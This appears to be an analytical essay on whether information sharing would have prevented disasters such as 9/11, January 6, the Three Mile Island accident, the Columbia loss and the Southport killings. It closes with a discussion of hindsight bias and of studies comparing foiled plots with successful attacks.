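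The 9/11 Commission did not believe that prompt action on the memo would have uncovered the plot, though it might have made the FBI take its next warning more seriously. Its author was worried mainly about bombs on aircraft, not suicide pilots. Shelby suggested that investigating one person named in the memo could have led the FBI to his former classmate at an Arizona flight school, the hijacker Hani Hanjour. But that person was abroad, so the FBI would have had to watchlist him, catch him on his return and then investigate his old acquaintances, all before the attacks.

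The next warning came in August from Minnesota, where Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen with little knowledge of flying, was paying to train on a Boeing 747 simulator. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The FBI agent on the case suspected a hijacking plot and wanted to search his laptop, but headquarters thought the evidence too weak for a criminal warrant. An intelligence warrant required evidence linking him to a foreign power, which could include a terrorist group. French officials connected him to a Chechen rebel leader, but FBI lawyers decided this was not enough.

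British officials received a request for information about Moussaoui on 21 August and did not prioritise it over their many other terrorism inquiries. They looked again after the attacks, and on 13 September they obtained intelligence that he had attended an al-Qaeda training camp. Ahmed Ressam, a captured terrorist who was already cooperating with American investigators, also recognised him from the Afghan camps. The Commission concluded that either piece of information would have "broken the logjam" over the warrant.

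The Moussaoui case is the clearest information gap among the events before 11 September. The missing fact was available, and the agents knew why they needed it, had asked for it and were ready to act as soon as they had it. The solution was therefore to answer their request urgently rather than set up another channel. The likely result of the search is less certain. Moussaoui had received money from Ramzi Binalshibh, an organiser of the attacks, but tracing that link would have required quick help from Germany. The Commission thought that publicity about the arrest might have disrupted the plot sooner.

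On 23 August, George Tenet, who headed the CIA and the wider intelligence community, received a briefing about Moussaoui titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He regarded the case as the FBI's and did not raise it with the FBI or the White House. The FBI's acting director learned of the arrest only on 11 September.

### What the September 11 inquiries blamed

The *Final Report* (2002) of Congress's Joint Inquiry found that no intelligence had identified the "time, place, and specific nature" of the September 11 attacks, but that agencies held clearly relevant information. They had not used it for several reasons, according to an extract from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. For example, they overlooked some items and did not pass on others because they did not recognise their importance. The investigators were cautious about the consequences, writing that "No one will ever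 know what might have happened" (Fox News, *Excerpts from congressional joint intelligence report on 9/11 attacks*). Kyl and Roberts, in *Additional Views*, warned that ordinary members of the two committees could not easily judge how thorough the staff's report was.

The 9/11 Commission listed ten missed "operational opportunities". A later presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction (the WMD Commission) wrote in *Terrorism*, a chapter of its 2005 report, that at least nine of these involved some failure to share information. It added that the 9/11 Commission had not found that better sharing would have prevented the attacks.

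Sorting the same ten by what went wrong first gives a different result. In five, the CIA had a specific fact about the hijackers or their associates and did not get it to the FBI. In one, the CIA made no plan to follow the men after Kuala Lumpur. In the other four, all in August 2001, agencies had the information but did not see its significance or connect it with other reports, and often shared it poorly as a result.

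Some of those blamed thought that hindsight explained much of the criticism. In the CIA's *Joint Response to OIG Report* (2005), seventeen officers argued that nobody could know what earlier watchlisting would have achieved. They pointed out that the Inspector General's office had inspected their centre in August 2001 and described it as well run. They also noted that in spring 2001 the aviation regulator had told airlines and airports that terrorists might hijack planes for suicide attacks, but that no group seemed to be planning this. The officers had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the lack of any real response to that warning is strong evidence that another general report about aircraft as weapons would have changed little. In October 2005 the CIA's director, Porter Goss, declined to set up a board to consider disciplining individuals, according to a statement in *Small Wars Journal*.

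In several cases, agencies waited for one another to act. In December 1998, Tenet wrote to senior officials that "We are at war" with al-Qaeda and that he wanted no resources spared. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, thought the memo applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for everyone else. When the NSA picked up the first names of the men going to Kuala Lumpur, it could have found Hazmi's full name in its own database, but it waited for another agency to ask. In 2001 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, assumed that the FBI was doing what was needed about the threat and did not ask what it was doing.

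The 9/11 Commission contrasted the response in summer 2001 with that in December 1999, when the government did mobilise. In 1999, Jordan had arrested 16 al-Qaeda members, and a US customs agent had caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives from Canada. Both stories were on the evening news, so local police and airport managers knew of the danger and knew that others did too. In summer 2001, almost all the warnings were secret, and FBI field offices did little. The theory of common knowledge predicts this difference, but the comparison covers only two periods, which also differed in other ways. In 1999 officials were already worried about computer failures at the new year, and an arrest is a far more specific warning than a rise in threatening talk.

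### The Christmas Day plot and "connecting the dots"

The 9/11 Commission named resistance to sharing information as the biggest obstacle to "connecting the dots". Congress passed a reform law in 2004, and the government merged its watchlists and set up the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) to bring together intelligence from every agency.

In August 2009 Russell Travers, a deputy director of the National Counterterrorism Center, argued in *Information Sharing, Dot Connecting and Intelligence Failures* (Travers, 2009) that this diagnosis was mistaken. He said it treated analysis like a children's puzzle in which the dots are already numbered, whereas analysts don't know beforehand which facts belong together, and many of the facts are wrong. Laws, privacy and promises to foreign governments also prevent some information from ever going to everyone. He thought agencies talked about sharing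 to avoid deciding which of them should do what, and that they had to settle "who does what" before "who gets what".

Travers used the watchlist as his main example. Before 2001 the government had four classified databases and 13 watchlists that did not work together, so he blamed the failure over Mihdhar and Hazmi more on a broken screening system than on poor sharing. This understates the role of sharing. When Mihdhar applied for a visa in June 2001, consular staff checked the State Department's system and found nothing because the CIA had not supplied his name. Even if the system was poor, it would have alerted them had his name been in it.

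Four months after Travers wrote his essay, a plot tested the reformed system. On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. The bomb burned but did not explode, and passengers and crew overpowered him. In November his father had told American officials in Nigeria that he feared his son had fallen under the influence of extremists in Yemen. The embassy passed this on, but the State Department misspelled the name when it checked for a visa and missed that he had one. NCTC staff entered him in their main database but thought the evidence was too weak to put him on the lists that lead to extra screening or a flight ban. Other analysts had reports that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning an attack.

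The White House review, published in January 2010, concluded that the government had enough information to potentially disrupt the plot, and that the analysts who needed this information had access to it. Nobody had connected the information, and responsibility for following up leads was unclear. In May, the Senate intelligence committee listed 14 points of failure. Several involved sharing. The CIA had not distributed some key reports until after the attempt, and computer settings had kept some FBI analysts from seeing relevant material. But the committee also found that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking every terrorist threat. The WMD Commission had already warned in *Terrorism* that the NCTC and the CIA's counterterrorism centre were fighting over their roles.

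Sims and Gallucci (2010), in *Action, not sharing, is key to intelligence gathering*, went further than the White House and argued that passing information around the intelligence agencies wastes time and buries the important item among others. They wanted an embassy that trusts its source to be able to flag a name directly to airlines. A ticket agent who knew of a father's fears could then act on them when the son paid cash and checked no bags. Their evidence was mostly historical analogy, and they did not estimate how many innocent travellers such flags would delay. But extra screening burdens travellers less than a flight ban, so it could be worthwhile even if most of the flags were false.

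Their proposal is itself a way of sharing information with someone who can act on it. The two sides disagreed sharply about one plot partly because "connecting the dots" can mean either passing on information or interpreting it. For Abdulmutallab, the most useful missing fact was that he had a visa, which a correctly spelled search would have found and the State Department could have revoked. Officials might still not have revoked it, since they had already judged the father's warning too weak to justify stronger measures. The intelligence failure was mainly one of interpretation, made worse because nobody was responsible for pursuing a vague lead.

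### The attack on the US Capitol

On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump broke into the Capitol while Congress was confirming his election defeat. Many had discussed violence openly online. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in 2023 that all ten agencies it reviewed had identified potential threats beforehand. The GAO found that some had not fully processed this information or shared it with the agencies responsible for security.

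*Planned in Plain Sight*, a 2023 report on the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate's homeland security committee, focused on the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office. Both had received tips and seen violent posts. The staff concluded that both had played down the overall threat, partly because analysts judged posts one at a time and doubted that each was credible. The intelligence office issued no bulletin about January 6. Two FBI field offices sent limited reports the evening before.

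Before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, an FBI report from Norfolk, Virginia, described calls for "war" in Washington. It reached the Capitol Police's intelligence unit but not the chief, Steven Sund. This was an information gap, but the force already had a similar warning of its own. On 3 January, its analysts had written near the end of a long assessment that Congress itself was the target. The force's daily reports, however, rated the chance of disorder as low.

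Sund could have used a clearer warning to put more officers on duty with better equipment, but he depended on others for larger measures. He has said that he asked for National Guard support on 4 January and that the officials who oversaw him did not agree to it, although they disputed parts of his account. On the day of the attack, he urgently requested the Guard after the crowd had broken through the police lines, and it took more than three hours to arrive at the Capitol. Earlier information might have reduced the damage, but the chain of command was so slow during the attack that it probably would not have acted quickly on a warning beforehand.

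### The Hamas attack on Israel

On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters broke through the fence around Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. More than a year earlier, Israeli intelligence had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for such an attack, which it called Jericho Wall. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that an Israeli analyst had warned in July that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised her work but considered the scenario imaginary.

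The army's own investigators reported in February 2025 that officers had believed Hamas did not want a full-scale war and could at most carry out a limited raid through about eight points on the border. Hamas actually had more than 60 routes. During the night before the attack, officers also noticed unusual signs, including Hamas members switching on Israeli SIM cards. They consulted one another, found less alarming explanations and did not substantially reinforce the border. Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, said in March 2025 that it had received versions of the plan in 2018 and 2022 but had not treated them as a threat to prepare for.

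In these inquiries the organisations investigated themselves, and the army did not examine political leaders' decisions. In November 2025 a panel of former senior officers, led by the retired general Sami Turgeman, judged several of the army's inquiries inadequate and criticised the long failure to respond to Jericho Wall. The army's chief of staff then dismissed several senior officers.

This is the clearest interpretation failure of the five cases. Nobody in Israel knew the date of the attack, but the army had Hamas's plan, a report that Hamas was practising it and several hours of warning signs. The army also had the authority and the troops to strengthen the border, and doing so for one night would have been a small burden compared with the possible loss. Another copy of the plan would not have helped, because the people receiving it had already decided that Hamas would not carry it out.

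| Case | Main broken link | Other breaks | Would the missing information have changed the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Interpret | Pass on; decide who patrols | Possibly, by making Hawaii a more believable target |
| 11 September 2001 | Pass on, after the CIA failed to interpret | Decide and act | Yes for the *Cole* agents and the Moussaoui warrant; doubtful for FBI headquarters |
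| Christmas Day, 2009 | Interpret | Pass on; decide who follows up | Possibly, if officials had found and revoked the visa |
| US Capitol, 2021 | Interpret | Pass on; decide and act | In part, through better-prepared police |
| Israel, 2023 | Interpret | Decide and act | Probably not, unless it included the date |

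## Inquiries into accidents and preventable killings

An intelligence warning nearly always needs interpreting before anyone can respond to it. In other fields, a rule or written procedure sometimes determines the response in advance, so the main question is whether the information will arrive.

### The conviction missing from the FBI's database

On 5 November 2017, Devin Kelley shot and killed 26 people and wounded 22 at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. Five years earlier, while he was in the US Air Force, a court martial had convicted him of assaulting his wife and stepson. Federal law bars people with such convictions from buying guns, and licensed dealers must check each buyer against FBI databases. Kelley passed these checks because the Air Force had never sent the FBI his fingerprints or the outcome of his case. The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) investigated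 the omission in its *Report of Investigation into the United States Air Force’s Failure to Submit* (2018).

The Air Force missed six chances to report the Texas church shooter to the FBI. According to Axios' *Report shows Air Force failed to flag Texas church shooter to FBI* (2018), it should have sent his fingerprints on four dates between June 2011 and his conviction in November 2012, and a report on the outcome of his case on two other occasions. UPI (2018) reported that some Air Force investigators did not know of the requirement or were unclear about it.

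This case meets the counterfactual test more fully than any of the intelligence failures. The Air Force had the record, the database was the right place for it, and nobody at the FBI or the gun shop would have had to judge how dangerous Kelley was. The Hill's *IG* quotes the Inspector General's conclusion that no licensed dealer could lawfully have sold Kelley a gun if the FBI had had his fingerprints.

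That claim covers only licensed dealers. The chance that a report prevents harm is the chance that the recipient responds, multiplied by the chance that the response works. A dealer who saw the record would almost certainly have refused the sale, but private sellers in Texas do not have to run a check, so Kelley might have found a gun elsewhere. If half of the refused buyers in his position would have done so, reporting his record would have had roughly an even chance of preventing the shooting.

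Survivors and relatives sued the government, whose lawyers argued that Kelley would have armed himself some other way. In July 2021 a federal judge, Xavier Rodriguez, found it more likely than not that a proper report would have deterred the attack, and held the government 60% responsible. The government agreed in 2023 to settle for $144.5 million. "More likely than not" means only a probability above one half, so the ruling leaves room for considerable doubt. Kelley kept going to licensed dealers when private sales were open to him, but this supports the ruling only weakly, because he passed every check and had no reason to look elsewhere until a dealer refused him.

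The Sutherland Springs shooting is a strong argument for getting convictions into the database, but not for a new reporting duty, because the duty already existed. Inspectors had found the armed services neglecting it in 1997 and again in 2015, and DoD OIG (2020) reports that its earlier evaluations had found "repeated deficiencies". The Defense Department therefore knew that records were going missing and did too little about it. A better remedy would work even if an investigator forgot to send the records. For example, the Air Force could keep each case file open until the FBI confirmed that it had the fingerprints.

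The rule also works only when the record is clear. In 2015, the FBI could not determine within three business days whether Dylann Roof's drug arrest disqualified him from buying a gun. The law then allowed the dealer to complete the sale, and Roof used the pistol to kill nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina.

### A valve that stuck open twice

Training and written procedures also prescribe much of how nuclear plant operators respond, and at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the prescribed response was wrong.

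At about 4am on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stuck open and the reactor began to lose cooling water. The valve was on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. With the valve open, the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system turned to steam, and the steam pushed water up into the tank. The tank's gauge showed it filling while the reactor was losing water. Operators had learned to treat a full tank as a sign of too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were keeping the core covered. They took more than two hours to stop the leak, and about half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

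Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same maker, Babcock & Wilcox. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes an event that began almost exactly like the later accident. His operators also interfered with the emergency pumps because the gauge reading was rising. But the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so there were no serious consequences.

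*Report Of The President's Commission*, from the official inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, found that Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had both investigated the Davis-Besse event. Neither told other plants what their operators should do if the same thing happened there.

Some people at Babcock & Wilcox had tried to get customers warned, according to *A Little Background*, Devanney's hostile account of the company's conduct. Joe Kelly, an engineer, suggested it in a memo on 1 November 1977. Frank Walters of Nuclear Services, the separate department responsible for training and procedures, replied that the Davis-Besse operators had done the right thing. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who headed the company's work on emergency cooling, sent a much stronger memo. Six months later, Nuclear Services was still asking another manager whether Dunn's advice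 might cause a different problem. The department had no answer when the accident happened, 13 months after Dunn's memo.

The operators at Three Mile Island faced an information gap, and closing it would probably have prevented the accident. They followed their training, so they would probably have followed a corrected instruction too. Dunn's advice, to leave the pumps running until the water was safely below its boiling point, was also easy to use. Operators could follow it without knowing that a valve was stuck open, which mattered because a light on the control panel wrongly suggested that the valve had closed.

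Devanney's *TMI Lessons* recounts that the plant's owner claimed $4 billion from its regulator, the NRC, for failing to tell it about Davis-Besse, and that the NRC rejected the claim. But a plain account of that event might not have been enough, because the operators needed somebody to turn the facts into an instruction. Walters knew the facts and drew the wrong lesson from them, and a training officer at the plant could easily have done the same.

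The plant therefore lacked information because of other breakdowns at the manufacturer. Walters's reply was an interpretation failure. The long delay after Dunn's memo was a coordination failure, because one department understood the danger and another controlled the instructions. More incident reports would have done little to fix either problem, since relief valves had already stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors. The company needed a named person with the power to decide, by a set date, whether an engineer's warning should become an instruction to customers.

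### The pictures NASA did not take

Unlike Babcock & Wilcox, the US space agency, NASA, lacked the facts it needed, and it turned down a chance to get them. On 16 January 2003, about a minute after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. According to a case study by NASA (2013), nobody noticed until staff reviewed the launch photographs the next day, and these did not show whether the wing was damaged. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got in through a hole the foam had made in the wing, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

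Military satellites or telescopes could have photographed the wing in orbit. Engineers and managers requested such pictures three times, and the accident investigators counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to the text of their report on Spaceflight Now. NASA withdrew the request on 22 January, after Linda Ham, who led the team managing the flight, could not find anyone with a formal requirement for the pictures. The engineers assessing the damage could not get pictures without first showing that it was serious, which they needed the pictures to do.

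Ham had told colleagues that she did not think much could be done about damage during the flight, but nobody had checked. If she was right, the pictures could not have changed any decision. Engineers later worked out for the investigators that NASA could have launched another shuttle, Atlantis, by about 10 February if it had discovered the damage early in the flight and skipped some of the usual tests. Columbia's crew could have stayed alive until about 15 February. The rescue would have been dangerous and might have failed, but NASA would very likely have tried it. In 1970, when it knew that the Apollo 13 crew was in trouble, it made every effort to bring them home.

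Harold Gehman, who chaired the investigation, was more cautious when he testified to Congress before the rescue study was finished. He said it was unknown whether pictures would have changed the outcome, as the journalist Tim Furniss reported. He also said that bureaucracy had stopped NASA from accepting an offer of pictures from the government's mapping agency.

NASA had misjudged the danger of foam loss before the argument about pictures began. Engineers considered foam loss dangerous early in the shuttle programme, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA*. But shuttles kept losing foam and landing safely. The Board's *History As Cause* (2003) found that foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. NASA came to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem.

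The safe landings were weaker evidence than they seemed, because there were too few to rule out a very large danger. Investigators identified six earlier flights that had lost foam from that spot. Even if each such loss had a 30% chance of destroying the shuttle, all six flights would still land safely about 12% of the time (0.7⁶).

A duty to share information would not have helped Columbia's crew, because nobody knew about the hole. The engineers only suspected damage, and the managers who had the power to check did not share their suspicion. In another chapter of its report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that "organizational barriers" had kept safety information from getting through and stifled disagreement. One of its remedies, simpler than changing NASA's culture, was to routinely take pictures of every shuttle in orbit, so that engineers would no longer have to justify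 a request for them.

### Many agencies and no owner

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old with a knife attacked a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. He murdered three girls and injured eight other children and two adults. Schools, police, social workers, mental health services and counter-terrorism officers had all dealt with him over the previous five years. The Southport Inquiry (2026), led by the retired judge Adrian Fulford, found that these agencies often shared information poorly. But Fulford's "single most important conclusion" was that none of them took responsibility for the danger he posed to other people.

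That danger was clear by the end of 2019. In October, aged 13, he told a children's helpline that he wanted to kill another pupil, and he admitted to police that he had carried a knife to school about ten times. The school expelled him. In December he went back with a knife and a hockey stick, failed to reach the boy he wanted to kill, and attacked a different pupil at random.

The agencies' response to that attack is the best evidence of whether sharing information would have been enough, because they met and pooled much of what they knew. Six days after the attack, social workers met two police forces, mental health staff, both of his schools and officers from Prevent, the government's programme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism. They found no evidence that he or his brother was at risk of significant harm. But they were meeting under child protection rules, which deal with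 danger to a child, and the main danger was to other people. At a meeting in January 2020, agencies discussed who should assess his risk but did not settle on a lead agency. The notes record a remark that his new school, The Acorns, had been left "holding the baby". By March, the council had moved his case down to a voluntary family support service.

The Acorns also referred him to Prevent three times, in December 2019 and in February and April 2021. Officers closed each case because they saw no sign he was being drawn into terrorism. Fulford thought that, given the information officers should have had, all three should have gone to a panel of several agencies. He accepted that Prevent was not a perfect fit for someone fascinated by violence who had no clear ideology. Unless Prevent had changed how it judged such cases, a fourth referral would probably have been closed too.

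Poor information sharing still did harm. Youth justice staff rated his risk of serious harm as medium in March 2020 and low that December, apparently without knowing he had said he intended to use the knives. Each agency that lost part of his history found it easier to explain away the next incident. In March 2022, The Acorns sent his full safeguarding record to his next school, which did not open it until after the killings. A stricter duty to share would not have helped there, because The Acorns had already shared the record.

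Fulford's main example of the harm is from 17 March 2022, when the boy went missing and police found him on a bus with a knife. He told them he had wanted to stab someone, and he mentioned making poison. The two trainee constables who dealt with him took him home. Fulford concluded that if the agencies had understood his history, police would have arrested him and, in all probability, searched the house. They would have found the seeds he had bought to make ricin, a deadly poison, and a terrorist manual on his computer.

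This is a convincing case of missing information changing a response, with two qualifications. First, the same police force, Lancashire Constabulary, had visited the boy about the knives in October 2019, so some of the missing history was in its own files. Second, the constables had enough to arrest him without any history, because they found him in public with a knife and he told them what it was for. The police put the incident down to his mental health. The force's chief constable accepted in *Statement from Chief Constable Sacha Hatchett* (Hatchett, 2026) that it could have arrested him that day and had not adequately assessed the risk.

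In the week before the attack, the boy's parents learned that he was collecting weapons and still intended to attack someone outside the home, but they told nobody. Fulford wrote that if they had, the police would "undoubtedly" have arrested him. They probably would have, since a search would have found the ricin, but "undoubtedly" is too strong given how the police responded when they had earlier found him with a knife and heard his admission. The same question about the likely police response arises over the 2026 shootings at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, where an AI company had the earlier warning.

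Fulford recommended that the inquiry's second phase consider a single agency or structure to record, monitor and coordinate work with young people who pose a high risk of serious harm. He also wanted the agencies to assess risk in the same way. A psychiatrist had proposed a system that would let every agency see the others' records, but Fulford thought this was probably unachievable. Putting one agency in charge and sharing a method of assessment could achieve much the same result. In the Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026), the government agreed with all 67 of the inquiry's recommendations. It also set up a taskforce to examine how agencies decide who is responsible for a risk, especially when a case moves between them.

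Middle East Eye argued that the single structure already existed in Dovetail, a scheme for managing Prevent cases that started in Lancashire in 2016 and closed in March 2024. But Dovetail was running when all three of The Acorns' referrals failed, and it was for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism, so a new structure would need a wider remit. *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance* (Merrick, 2026) reports that councils made a similar point to the inquiry in October 2026. They asked for guidance on people prone to violence, so that they would not have to decide whether someone was a potential terrorist.

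### When the response is already fixed

These cases suggest that sharing information prevents the most harm when the recipient's response is fixed before the information arrives. A gun dealer has to refuse a buyer with a disqualifying conviction, and a plant operator follows the written procedure, so in both cases one more message would probably have changed what someone did. Columbia's managers, by contrast, could decide for themselves whether to look at the wing. In Southport, no agency was responsible for responding to a child who was dangerous to others, so each new report led to another round of referrals.

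A fixed response also has to suit the danger. Prevent's officers consistently responded to the boy in Southport by closing his case, and the operators' fixed response to a full tank at Three Mile Island destroyed the reactor. Setting a rule in advance keeps the recipient from hesitating, but also makes them less likely to notice that the rule is wrong. Rules work best where the danger is easy to define, as with a criminal conviction. Nobody could write an equally simple rule for a teenager's remarks about violence without also covering thousands of harmless ones.

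Four disasters cannot establish the pattern. Inquiries examine cases where a record failed to arrive, but nobody holds one when a dealer turns a buyer away and nothing happens. They also cannot show how many refused buyers get a gun elsewhere. Studies of background-check reporting can provide better evidence by comparing gun deaths before and after states send more records to the database. If the pattern holds, those deaths should fall. Extra reports should help much less where the recipient has no set response to them, as with the close calls between aircraft that the US aviation regulator already had on file before the January 2025 collision over Washington.

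## Comparing failures with successes, and the effect of hindsight

An inquiry begins after a disaster, so investigators study the warnings that failed and seldom those that worked. Choosing cases by their outcome hides whatever the failures and successes have in common. For example, investigators might find that in eight of ten disasters an agency had kept a warning to itself. If agencies also did so in eight of ten cases where nothing bad happened, their silence may have made no difference.

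Successes are harder to study than failures. Grabo points out in *Warning Intelligence* that "it rarely can be proved" that a forecast allowed a country to avert disaster, and that governments keep many of the details secret. Investigators also know the outcome of the events they review.

### What knowing the ending does to judgement

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of knowing an outcome in three experiments with students in Israel. He recalls in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor strongly influenced this work.

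In the first, about 370 students read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had happened. Each of these four groups got a different outcome, so three of the four were false. The table gives the average estimates for the Gurkha war from 100 of the students, 20 in each group.

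| Outcome | Estimate by students told no ending | Estimate by students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind across all the events. In every one, students who were told an ending thought it had been more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

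The ending also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, students rated the fact that British officers had learned caution after early defeats at 5.78 if told the British had won, 4.11 if told the Gurkhas had won, and 4.28 if not told who won. Similarly, when an investigator reads old files after an attack, the reports that fit the attack will stand out.

Trying to ignore the ending barely helped. In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the ending. Those who had been told an ending guessed 8.7 points too high. An investigator judging what an official should have foreseen faces much the same task as the students in the third experiment.

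Later replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. One from 2021, with 890 participants, found a clear effect, but the database records the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. The bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain and may differ for investigators who spend months on thousands of documents. An increase of 11 points also would not make a remote possibility look nearly certain. Hindsight bias is a reason to give less weight to an inquiry's claim that a danger was obvious, but not to dismiss the whole inquiry.

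### One warning among thousands

The way investigators search the files can mislead them more than hindsight bias does. They know the attack's target, date and method, and they look for reports that match. Suppose an agency received 5,000 threat reports in a year, none connected with the attack, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching some striking detail by coincidence. Investigators would find five matches on average, and the chance of finding at least one would be over 99%.

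*Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) examines the proposition that accurate signals are always "in the pipeline" before a major intelligence failure. Intelligence files are so large that investigators would nearly always find something that looked like an accurate signal, even if nobody had known about the plot.

Now suppose one report did come from someone who knew of the plot, and 40 others that year were just as specific and alarming but false. Before the attack, a careful reader would have given the true report a 1 in 41 chance of being right, or about 2.4%. If two officers could check a report in a week, checking all 41 would take 82 weeks of one officer's time, which a large agency could spare. Closing the airports 41 times would be absurd. It could therefore be fair to criticise the agency for making no enquiries, but not for keeping the airports open.

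### Why Betts thought failures were inevitable

False alarms can also ruin the reputation of the person who raises them. According to a footnote in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978), the Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did that October, when Egypt and Syria invaded. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had wrongly predicted an attack in May and could no longer persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. Another footnote tells the story of a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. People came to him each year predicting war, and he always denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he reputedly said. With one prediction a year, he would have been right about 96% of the time but missed both world wars.

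Betts argued that no reorganisation could prevent such failures, because the evidence is ambiguous and reforms decay. He blamed the major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. Kitchens quotes him in *Crisis and Intelligence* as writing that decision makers had made most of the crucial mistakes and collectors of information few. He kept to this view in a later book, according to the CIA's review *Enemies of Intelligence*.

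Betts also had little faith in the usual remedies. A devil's advocate, for example, takes up time that leaders do not have, and leaders who listen to one who is wrong replace one error with another. After the 1973 war, reformers proposed that Israel appoint a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, strengthen the foreign ministry's research department and create a central evaluation unit. Betts noted that the United States already had equivalents of all three, yet American intelligence had also failed to foresee the war. A single war is weak evidence, but inquiries rarely look for evidence of this kind.

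Failure is "inevitable" over a long series of threats, not in each case. If a government handles 95% of serious threats correctly and faces 50 of them, it has only an 8% chance of avoiding failure altogether. Raising its success rate to 99% would increase that chance to about 60% and cut the expected number of failures from 2.5 to 0.5. Failures would still happen eventually, but the reform would be well worth making.

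Betts drew his conclusion about decision makers from well-known failures, so it has the same weakness as an inquiry's findings. The records are also biased towards his conclusion, because a report that a leader ignores remains as evidence, whereas there may be no document to show that collectors missed a fact entirely.

### Dahl's comparison of attacks with foiled plots

Erik Dahl, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, tried to correct for this by studying successes too. His *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers learned Japan's plans and commanders used that knowledge to win. He also examines nine other surprise attacks, from the start of the Korean War to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. For terrorism, he compares the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa and the September 11 attacks with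 a New York plot that the FBI stopped in 1993.

He found that preventing an attack takes both a specific tactical warning of what the attackers are about to do and decision makers receptive enough to listen and respond. Before the embassy bombings, officials already understood that al-Qaeda was hostile, but they had no warning specific enough to make them act.

The New York plot is a particularly useful comparison because the same agencies had missed an earlier attack in the city. In February 1993, extremists bombed the World Trade Center. A few months later, the FBI arrested another group that was planning to bomb the United Nations headquarters, a federal building and two road tunnels. The FBI had an informant in the group and caught members mixing fuel and fertiliser. Dahl (2008), in *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, argues that the agencies' organisation therefore cannot explain why they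 stopped only the second attack. He thinks the first bombing pushed police to look for similar groups and made senior officials more willing to listen.

The need for a specific warning is a reason to collect and share information, because somebody has to obtain the crucial fact and get it to the people who can use it. But decision makers also have to be receptive, and more reports of the same kind will probably not persuade officials who have already dismissed the danger.

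Dahl's comparison cannot show how much each condition matters, because Midway and the New York arrests each followed a disaster, when agencies were searching harder and leaders were paying more attention. Receptiveness is also hard to judge afterwards. If the only evidence that leaders were receptive is that they acted, the condition is met by definition whenever they act. A better test would use evidence from before the warning, such as how the same leaders responded to an earlier one.

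A review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* found the nine shorter cases in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* thin. The reviewer also objected that Dahl does not say how American leaders, had they listened, could have prevented the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. Those cases fail the counterfactual test unless the leaders had some way to respond.

Dahl also collected a much larger set of successes. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) lists 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and October 2010. Police, intelligence services or other outsiders stopped 128 of them. Another 15 failed during the attempt, the plotters called off nine, and in 24 cases the reason was unclear. The table shows what helped to stop the 128. Some plots appear in more than one row.

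| What helped to stop the plot | Plots in the US (89) | Plots overseas (39) |
|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
| Intercepted communications | 11 | 6 |
| Intelligence or security operations abroad | 7 | 22 |
| Chance encounters with police or other officials | 8 | 1 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| Threats the plotters made in public | 5 | 0 |

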